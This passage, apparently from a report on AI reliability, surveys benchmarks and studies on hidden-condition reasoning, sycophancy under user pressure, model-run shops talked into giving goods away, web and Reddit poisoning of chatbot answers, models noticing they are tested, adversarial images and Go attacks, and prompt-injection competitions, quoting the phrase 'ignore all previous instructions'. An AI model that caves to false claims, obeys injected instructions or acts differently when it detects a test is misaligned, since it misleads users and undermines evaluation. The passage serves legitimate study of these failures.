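A model that now answers "drive" may have taken account of the car, or it may favour driving whenever someone asks about a car wash. Li and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by changing the question so that the car no longer mattered. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is the sensible answer.

They built 100 pairs of everyday questions on this principle, each with a small edit that reversed the sensible answer, and tested ten models as they stood in July 2026. In one version of each pair, an unstated condition makes the more troublesome option necessary, as with driving 50 metres. In the other it doesn't. The measure of success is the difference

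*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

where *p*<sub>A</sub> is how often the model chooses the troublesome option when it is necessary, and *p*<sub>R</sub> how often it does so when it isn't. A model that always recommended driving would score 100% on the original car-wash question, but its *S* would be zero.

| | Chosen when necessary | Chosen when unnecessary | Difference (from unrounded figures) |
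|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a hidden condition, but in nearly a fifth of its answers to the versions without one, it acted as if there were one. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people do, because the researchers kept only the pairs on which their raters largely agreed.

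The best models were close to the human raters overall, but the errors were concentrated in questions like the original one, where an object has to be at the destination. The models chose driving only 46% of the time on average when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. Some of these models had done well on the car-wash question, so a correct answer to that famous version is weak evidence that a model will answer similar questions correctly.

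### Whether fixes carry over to new questions

A user can sometimes fix the car-wash error by changing the instructions. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the plain question wrong in all 20 attempts. When the instructions required the model to set out the situation and the task before choosing an action, it was right 85% of the time. Stating the goal first puts the need to wash the car into the context, where it can affect the tokens that follow.

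The same remedy worked less well in a realistic setting. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested it on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which passed 100 times out of 100 with those instructions alone. When they were part of longer sets of instructions of the kind companies use in products, the model passed 0 times out of 20 with one set and 6 out of 20 with another.

Li and colleagues tested three general instructions, such as to list the conditions the goal requires, on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model clearly improved the model's ability to tell the paired questions apart, by about four points. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions barely changed its results on questions with a hidden condition, where it was already doing well. The instruction also made it choose the troublesome option about five points more often when that option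 wasn't needed.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, they report that simple instructions closed much of the gap on 1,145 new questions with an impossible step hidden among distracting numbers. Some involve carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. But every question in their test contains such a trap, so an instruction that made a model suspicious of everything would also raise its score. Without matching questions that contain no trap, we can't tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from such suspicion.

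Claude Opus 4.7 did best on these new questions, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time, while eight of the 12 models did so less than 30% of the time. These figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers rewrote the questions until a strong model failed them and then kept the ones that exposed a failure.

When Wu and colleagues removed the distracting task and asked about the underlying fact directly, models that had failed the trick question could often supply it. In 44% of its answers, GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and then carried out the task anyway. For example, a model might note that a spoon has holes and then calculate how many trips it would take to carry water with it. Trick questions therefore test whether a model applies its knowledge at the right moment, which a test of the knowledge alone would not measure.

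### Games without instructions

Developers can train a model on a famous question, but preparing it for an unpublished problem is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test that the ARC Prize Foundation built on this principle. The test consists of 135 small, turn-based video games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The games contain no words, numbers or instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

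Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on first encounter. "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore means that at least two people finished each game, not that everyone could.

The scoring is stricter than counting games won. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the foundation stops a model after about five times the human number of actions.

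At the release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 0.20%. These models could write working software and answer graduate-level questions, yet they made almost no progress in games that ordinary people finished, usually in a few minutes. Levels finished slowly earned very little, so a model could score 0.50% by slowly finishing some early levels rather than by winning one game in 200.

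By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This score is for ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and keeps the notes the model chooses to carry forward. The harness is the same for every company's models, so 62.7% is the fair figure to compare with other models' scores.

Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. It scored 96.7% there even with the reasoning setting at "none", so keeping earlier work seems to have mattered more than thinking for longer. At the highest reasoning setting in that harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. People were still far cheaper, since the Standard run cost about $475 for each of its 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly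 $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

OpenAI announced the 99.9% figure, and many reports compared it with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had made the same comparison. This comparison made AI look better than it was, although the rise with the same harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

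Astra's result is much stronger evidence of a general improvement than a right answer about strawberries, because the scored games were private and deliberately different from the public ones. Some of the gain could still come from training on similar games, which the foundation believes happened with its two earlier tests. When it checked Gemini 3 on one of them, the model's reasoning used the test's own number code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned.

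*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these tests, cites a finding that how hard a task is for people does not correlate with how hard it is for AI. A model that masters the games may therefore still recommend walking to the tyre shop. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, which many everyday problems lack.

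## False statements from users, web pages and staged tests

A model can also give a wrong answer because its context contains a false statement from a user, a web page or a forged document. The model can check the statement only against what it learned in training and the rest of the context. If neither contains much evidence against the statement, the model usually repeats it in its answer.

### How training can reward agreement

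When a model agrees with a user's false claim, the usual explanation is sycophancy, which researchers have most often traced to training on human approval. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Software turns their choices into a score called a reward, and developers adjust the model to make high-reward replies more probable. If raters slightly favour replies that agree with them, the reward will too, and training can make that preference much stronger.

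Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when this happens (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Suppose a user says something false, and raters prefer a reply that agrees over one that corrects the user 60% of the time (an invented figure). In the standard method, the gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds, so *g* = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies get one reward and all correcting replies get another, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by

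*e*<sup>*βg*</sup>

where *β* measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. A model that agreed 30% of the time before this training will agree 39% of the time if *β* is 1, and 76% if *β* is 5.

The effect is much weaker when the model was already sure of the facts. If it agreed only 1% of the time before, the same training with *β* at 5 raises that to 7%. A user should therefore find it harder to make a model abandon a correct answer about the capital of France than one about Tuvalu's visa rules. Shapira and colleagues show that a similar bias appears without further training if a product generates several replies and shows the one with the highest reward.

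Training on human ratings can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on whether raters prefer agreement or correction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human ratings and found only a modest preference for replies that validate the user. Ties were common, and the preference was often largest where agreeing was appropriate.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the usual explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The models were first pretrained, then given instruction training, in which they learned from example requests and replies, and then trained on preferences. The researchers measured how often each copy dropped a right answer under pressure, sided with the user's stated opinion, and gave flattering or uncritical personal advice. The table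 shows averages for the three models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Kind of sycophancy | After pretraining | After instruction training | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a right answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flattering or uncritical advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the rise in flattering advice came from the example replies that developers had selected for instruction training. Training made the models less sycophantic overall on factual disputes.

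These results are consistent with the mathematics, which predicts a rise only when the reward favours agreement, but they show that human raters needn't be the main cause. The three models are far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and outsiders can't repeat the test on those products because the companies don't release a copy of the model from each stage. Shapira and colleagues cite an account in which OpenAI blamed one lapse on giving too much weight to short-term user feedback, so the balance of causes may differ between developers.

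### When a user disputes a right answer

The simplest test of sycophancy is to ask a model a question and reply "Are you sure?" to its answer. The reply contains no evidence, so a model that was right has no reason to change its answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after this question. Some of the reversals must have corrected mistakes, but accuracy still fell by 17% on average.

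Other tests put more pressure on the model. Yang and colleagues used a factual test in which the simulated user first just disagrees, then claims expertise, then gives an argument and finally cites a source. The finished models dropped right answers at rates between 43% and 68%. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier work in which models agreed with plainly false sums and ChatGPT often couldn't defend a correct answer against invalid arguments.

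Researchers at the University of Arizona held longer conversations with seven models, as the university reports in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026). They repeated false statements, argued with increasing force, and gave the models a second chance to correct their errors. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were easier to mislead on obscure topics, as the mathematics of preference training would predict.

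Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again within one conversation. Marvin Slepian, the cardiologist who led the study, warned that a medical decision could then depend on when the user happened to stop asking. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable model, but mostly because it often answered sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably interpret those answers. Its ranking is therefore weak evidence that it accepted more falsehoods.

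Four of the seven, including DeepSeek-R1, corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. Slepian said the weaknesses had remained unfixed over the study's three years. That may be true of the seven models, but none is newer than early 2025, so the study can't show how 2026 models behave.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (October 2026) shows that the problem remains in some current models. It uses exercises in statics, which engineers use to calculate the forces in structures such as bridges. Each model received a student's correct solution with a question insisting that the solution was wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash confirmed the correct work only 56.5% of the time, and MiniMax-M3 73.0%. Two of the three freely downloadable models did worse than every proprietary one.

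Models differed more in how well they resisted the student than in how well they solved the problems, so mathematical skill was a poor predictor of which models would resist. Not every failure was sycophancy, since a model that can't solve a problem may reject the right solution without recognising it. The clearest cases of sycophancy are those where a model solved the problem itself and then told the student that the same solution was wrong.

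A model may reason correctly and still give in to a user's wrong answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested reasoning models on multiple-choice questions over eight rounds of pressure. In the models that reasoned well, the most common failure was to write out correct reasoning to the end, then switch to the user's wrong choice in the final answer. More reasoning can't prevent this error, because the reasoning is already correct.

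### Invented medical details

A user can also mislead a model without arguing, by mentioning something invented as though it were routine. For a study in *Communications Medicine*, Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented disease, symptom or laboratory test. Six models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. When the researchers told the models to use only clinically validated information and admit uncertainty, the average rate fell from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o improved the most, from 53% to 23%.

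A junior doctor might also hesitate to tell a consultant that a test doesn't exist, since medicine has thousands of rare diseases and a strange name is often real. But the doctor could look it up, while the models in this study had to answer without looking anything up. Few real patient notes contain invented diseases, so the percentages don't estimate how often a chatbot misleads a patient. They do suggest that a model may build on a misspelling or a half-remembered diagnosis instead of asking what the user meant.

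### Shops run by models

Anthropic's Project Vend showed how an agreeable model behaves when its decisions can lose money. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system.

Staff persuaded Claudius to hand out discount codes and give away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800, mainly because Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it paid.

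Many of these customers got a lower price from Claudius just by asking, without lying. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests, which is useful in a chatbot but loses money when the model runs a shop.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shop better tools for tracking costs and customers, and added another AI as its chief executive. The shop largely stopped losing money. Anthropic credited this more to fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, than to the AI executive, which tended to approve requests for generous treatment.

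Journalists at The Wall Street Journal tested their version of the shop more aggressively, Joanna Stern reported in the paper in December 2025. One persuaded the AI running it that charging for goods broke company rules, and it cut its prices to zero. After Andon Labs added the AI chief executive, a reporter produced forged documents in which the company's board suspended that executive's powers, and the goods became free again. By then the shop had given away a PlayStation 5 and ordered a live fish. It finished more than $1,000 in debt.

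The newspaper's staff were trying to break the shop and could keep trying until something worked, so their success is evidence about worst-case robustness. Ordinary customers would have done less damage, but any shop on the internet is open to people who are just as persistent and have a stronger motive. Even without a better model, software could limit the damage from tricks like the forged board papers by refusing any price below cost, whatever the model accepted.

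### The hot-dog championship

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain found that he could mislead chatbots by publishing an article on his own website, called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain explains that he ranked himself first based on an invented contest in South Dakota. The list also included real reporters, who had given permission, and people who didn't exist.

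Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's Claude did not. The chatbots that repeated the ranking sometimes noted that it might be a joke. Germain then added a line to the article saying that it was not satire, and they seemed to take it more seriously.

The trick worked because almost nothing else existed on the subject. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data on searches for the topic was a flat line. The models had learned nothing about hot-dog contests among technology reporters, so the products searched the web. The best match was the page Germain had just written, and no other page contradicted it. Germain points out that a search about Plato finds a vast number of sources that say much the same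 thing, so one false page has little effect.

A rival's failed attempt supports this explanation. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a similar article that ranked her first in a later contest in Paris, but the AI still named Germain as champion. By then his own site, a BBC article that called the story false, and several blog posts all mentioned his title. Germain thinks this coverage gave his version more weight in search, so the BBC article may have helped spread the claim it debunked.

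A false answer about hot dogs harms nobody, and the experiment is weak evidence of how chatbots handle well-known facts. But many questions about where to spend money, such as which clinic or accounting program is best, have few independent sources. Germain cites a study in which, for about 44% of such questions, ChatGPT drew on a blog post by a company that ranked itself first. People could trick search engines this way too, but a search engine shows whose page a claim comes from. A chatbot restates the claim in its own words, and readers who see an AI summary click on fewer links.

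Political falsehoods seem harder to plant. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and the monitoring company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR found that the chatbots did surprisingly well, while some search engines' AI summaries warranted more caution. News organisations cover wars and elections heavily, so the chatbots probably had accurate pages that contradicted the propaganda, whereas nobody had written a rebuttal of the hot-dog contest before Germain did.

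### Planted comments

A topic with many sources can also be vulnerable if chatbots keep using the same few. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three openly available systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations. Across 176 questions, between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites where the public can post or edit, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The systems repeatedly retrieved the same pages for different questions on a topic. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

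An attacker can therefore add a comment to a popular Reddit thread without knowing what any user will ask. In one of the researchers' examples, the planted sentence was "For the best Mexican food near Austin, choose Sol Azteca for authentic cuisine." The restaurant does not exist, but the system recommended it in its report alongside real ones and cited the Reddit thread as its source.

The attack works only if a search returns the altered page and the model then uses the planted text. With one altered page, the search returned it in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, the system's report mentioned the invented business 38% to 51% of the time. Multiplying the two lowest figures, then the two highest, gives an overall success rate between 22% and 39%. The rate after retrieval was similar, at 30% to 53%, when the planted sentence appeared in a full Reddit thread and made up at most 4% of the text.

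Zhang and colleagues used software that intercepted the search results and added the text before they reached the system, so nothing was planted on the real web. They could not test the attack on ChatGPT or Gemini, because those searches run on the companies' own computers, where the software could not intercept the results. About 12% of the citations in Gemini's research reports pointed to pages that the public can write on, so an attacker could plant text in Gemini's sources, but the attack's success rate there is unknown.

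404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking accused sellers of peptides and hormone treatments of secretly posting there to get into chatbots' answers. Zhang and colleagues simulated such an attack using 460 questions about risky supplements, and a single altered page led the system to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

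No defence tested stopped the attack without making the reports worse. Ignoring every page that the public can edit stopped it but excluded useful sources, since a Reddit thread is often the best source on whether a restaurant is good. Software that looked for suspicious text missed many planted recommendations because they read like sincere ones. Some attackers hide instructions to the model in a page, but a planted comment can work with just an ordinary false sentence.

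### Risky shopping sites

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. It published the results in November. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky sites appeared in 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 15% of Perplexity's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the shopper.

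Of the 718 sites classed as "risky", 351 were fraudulent and the other 367 were inactive, according to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*. Shoppers lose no money on an inactive site, but a criminal could later buy its address and open a fake shop there.

Clubic's *Chatbots IA* gives further reasons for caution. Podqi chose the brands and questions in advance and included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy. It also used different AI models to classify the sites in its two rounds of testing. Podqi sells protection against fake shops, so it gains from finding many of them. The percentages are best read as rates for these brands rather than for shopping in general.

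The pattern of risky answers resembles the hot-dog experiment. Answers about smaller brands were risky about twice as often as answers about large ones. The highest rate was for a question asking for a brand's regional websites, where 16% of answers included a risky site. About 40 of the brands involved had no local shop, so for them the question was based on a false assumption, and the only pages that fitted the description were fakes.

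Scammers can also impersonate a company that customers still look for after its real website has gone. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its official website disappeared. According to Futurism, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT recommended cloned versions of the shop when asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags.

### Google's change of policy

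Google responded to this kind of manipulation by changing its rules on spam, the techniques people use to deceive its search engine. Its *Spam policies for Google web search* now counts "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam, and a site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* compares the two versions of the policy and shows that the earlier definition covered only attempts to rank highly.

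Google told reporters that the new wording only clarified rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. If so, those rules had not stopped Germain. *AI-чатботи легко обманути*, from the Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua, reports that researchers could still get false claims into the AI's answers after the change, but gives no success rates.

A spam penalty also comes too late to stop a new page, because Google must first find the page and judge it deceptive, and the hot-dog article spread in less than a day. The policy may work better against companies that depend on their Google ranking for customers than against scammers, who can register another address. It does not apply to other companies' chatbots, which may find the same page in their own searches.

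### Rejecting what is true

Models can also make the opposite mistake and reject true statements. In November 2025, TechCrunch reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy couldn't convince Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024, that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles and search results, it accused him of faking them. He had forgotten to turn on its web search. After he turned it on, the model accepted the date and apologised.

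Wired found a similar failure in January 2026, hours after US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT denied that the capture had happened, while Gemini and Claude searched the web and confirmed it. ChatGPT had done what people ask of a sceptical chatbot by rejecting an extraordinary claim that contradicted what it had learned in training, though it would have seemed ignorant to a reader who knew the news.

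Anyone who wants a model to reject more false claims therefore also has to check whether it still accepts true ones. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, users give two models many corrections, some true and some false. The lenient model accepts 90% of the true corrections and 40% of the false ones, while the strict model accepts 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. A test that used only false corrections would make the strict model look four times as good.

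The two models are in fact equally good at telling true from false. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that began with radar operators, measures this ability with a quantity called *d′* (read "d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(share of true corrections accepted) − *z*(share of false corrections accepted)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For the lenient model, *z*(0.9) is 1.28 and *z*(0.4) is −0.25, so *d′* is about 1.5. For the strict model, *z*(0.6) is 0.25 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28, so *d′* is again about 1.5.

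One way to picture this is that each model scores every correction for plausibility and accepts those above a threshold. True corrections score about 1.5 standard deviations higher on average than false ones, but the two bell curves overlap. The strict model just has a higher threshold, so it accepts fewer false corrections but rejects more true ones. To accept 90% of true corrections and only 10% of false ones, a model would need a *d′* of about 2.6, which it could reach only by getting better at telling true corrections from false ones.

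Which threshold is better depends on how often users are right. The table shows how many of 100 corrections each model would handle properly.

| True corrections out of 100 | Lenient model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 84 | 66 |
| 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 20 | 66 | 84 |

A coding assistant should readily accept a programmer's report that its code crashed, because such reports are nearly always right. A shop's chatbot has reason to be strict with customers who insist they were promised a refund. The harm from each kind of mistake also matters, since wrongly accepting a new drug dose can do far more harm than wrongly questioning one.

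*Room to Reconsider* (2026) notes that most studies of disputed answers count the right answers that a model abandons but not the wrong ones that it corrects. It also cites an analysis of real models in which the pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy also affected agreement with users who were right. Suppressing that pattern would make a model less gullible, but also worse at accepting valid corrections.

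*Room to Reconsider* also found that how much a model could write before giving its new answer changed the balance between right answers abandoned and wrong answers corrected. A model that has to reply at once can only keep or change its answer. With room to reason, it can treat "Are you sure?" as a prompt to check its work, so the challenge can help even though it contains no information. The benefit is limited by the model's calibration, meaning how well it can tell when it was right.

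A model may also be easier to sway in one exchange than in another. A 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, which *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* summarises, found that models were overconfident in their first answers yet overreacted when someone contradicted them.

Claude's success with the hot dogs raises the same question. Germain's experiment included no obscure true story for comparison, so it can't show whether Claude judged the page better or was just harder to convince. If a few reporters really had held a contest in South Dakota, it might have left only one web page, written by the winner. A chatbot that ignored Germain's page because it was the only source would have ignored that one too.

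### Whether models recognise staged tests

Many of these results come from situations that researchers set up, and a model might respond differently if it could tell. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mix of test and real conversations and asked how likely each was to be a test. When one test and one real conversation were picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro had given the test the higher probability 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing. In Anthropic's automated safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked on being tested, without being asked, in about 13% of the conversations.

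## Deliberate attacks with engineered inputs

Most of the tricks described so far were ordinary sentences that a person thought of. An attacker can also search for a damaging input by trying thousands of candidates or by calculating one from the model's weights. Even a system that almost never fails in ordinary use can fail against this kind of search.

Worst-case robustness lags behind average-case robustness because developers and attackers have different tasks. Training improves a model on inputs similar to its training data, which is mostly what users send. An attacker can try a practically unlimited number of inputs unlike anything in that data. Because an attacker needs only one failure, the developer has to prevent all of them, including those nobody has thought of. Attackers also usually go last, so they can study a finished defence and design an input to get past it.

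### Altered images

Much of the early research on these attacks concerned programs that classify pictures. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a fast way to alter a picture so that a classifier misreads it:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*J*)

Here *x* is the original picture, written as a list of numbers for the brightness of each colour in each pixel, and *x*′ is the altered picture. *J* is the loss, the penalty the classifier would receive in training for its answer, so raising *J* pushes the classifier away from the right answer. The gradient, ∇*J*, is the rate at which the loss would change as each number increased. The sign function reduces each rate to its direction, +1 or −1, and *ε* sets the size of the change. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and *ε* is 2, a value of 120 becomes 122 if raising it would increase the loss, and 118 if lowering it would.

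The method shifts all the pixels at once. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method is designed to be fast, so it doesn't find the smallest change that works. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker calculates the loss for that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it. In the best-known example, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, a change too small to notice turns the classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

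Such small changes matter because their effects add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing any one by *ε* moves the loss up or down by only 0.0001 (an invented figure). If the changes are random, most of their effects cancel, and the loss typically changes by about 0.04. If the attacker uses the gradient to choose the direction of every change, none of the effects cancel, and the loss rises by about 15. Both altered pictures differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but a classifier that correctly labels pictures with random noise may still mislabel the attacker's version. Real neural networks don't add up effects this simply, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that they come close enough to be vulnerable.

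One network in that paper misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so its errors could not be spotted from its confidence. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an error rate of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for values of *ε* from 2 to 32. Some of those errors would have happened anyway, since classifiers also misclassify some unaltered photographs.

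These attacks can also work on physical objects. In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers that looked like graffiti on a stop sign, and a classifier labeled it a speed-limit sign. The same year, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle. Both groups targeted a known classifier. An attacker who lacks a model's weights can't calculate its gradient directly.

Developers can use the same formula for defence. In adversarial training, they generate altered pictures and train the classifier to label them correctly. This helps against the kind of alteration used in training, but attackers can switch to a stronger kind, for example by taking many small steps instead of a single large step.

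### Go programs that lose to a poor player

Even a system with extremely high average ability can be vulnerable to these attacks. KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs purely to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at its superhuman settings. The attacking programs did not play Go well, but they won by leading KataGo into serious blunders that it didn't make against normal opponents.

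The strategy also worked on other superhuman Go programs without any adjustment. Human experts could learn it and beat these programs consistently without a computer's help. Players who don't know the strategy, including nearly every professional, would still lose to KataGo.

Go should be one of the easiest places to fix such a weakness, because its rules are fixed, the program is far stronger than people, and it has trained against an opponent from the start. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained the program on hand-built examples of the dangerous positions, trained it over repeated rounds against new attackers, and changed the design of its neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood new attacking programs trained against the defended version.

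Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old cyclic attack, which involves a group of stones that forms a loop. The defended programs had learned to handle particular examples of the attack but not the attack in general. A language model is harder to defend than a Go program in at least one respect, because it accepts any text, while a Go player can only place a stone on an empty point or pass.

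### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Among attacks, developers of agents worry most about prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. A successful injection may make a chatbot give a bad answer, but an agent may also take harmful actions, such as sending someone's files to a stranger.

In December 2025, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an assessment by David C, one of its technical directors. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, such as a box for a surname, and a badly built website runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely with a parameterised query, which sends the visitor's text to the database separately from the command,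 so the database treats anything typed in that box as a surname.

Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which guarantees that a database will treat input as data, because instructions and data reach a model as tokens in the same context. Developers can label some of the text as data and train the model to prioritise real instructions, but this only makes the model more likely to treat the text correctly.

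David C gives the example of a system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A human reader doesn't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the text. Most people have heard of this version of the attack, and of the phrase "ignore all previous instructions", which social media users often send to accounts they suspect of being bots.

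Blocking that phrase doesn't help much. A filter that looks for the famous wording will stop people who copy it but miss anyone who rephrases it, and there are endless ways to do that.

### What the attack competitions found

Companies and government institutes now pay members of the public to attack models, which gives far better evidence than screenshots. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 leading models and got them to break their rules more than 62,000 times. Attacks hidden in third-party data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. These rates can't be based on all 1.8 million attempts, since 62,000 is only about 3.4% of that. With ten tries allowed, a selection of the attacks chosen by the organisers broke most models nearly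 100% of the time.

A competition the following year focused on hidden instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails in an inbox that contains one written by the attacker. The attacker wins if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack succeeds only if the assistant's reply also gives the user no sign that anything is wrong.

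Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages a criminal would normally lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning. The companies behind several of the models sponsored the competition, and their employees helped write the paper, but the results were unflattering for all of them.

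Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models.

This is indirect evidence about the hidden line in a CV, one of the simplest kinds of injection. Such a line probably fails against the most robust models but could still work against a weaker or older one, and a job applicant can't tell which model the recruiter uses.

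A few participants were responsible for many of the successful attacks. One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Finding such an attack takes skill, but anyone could copy it afterwards.

### What developers report about their newest models

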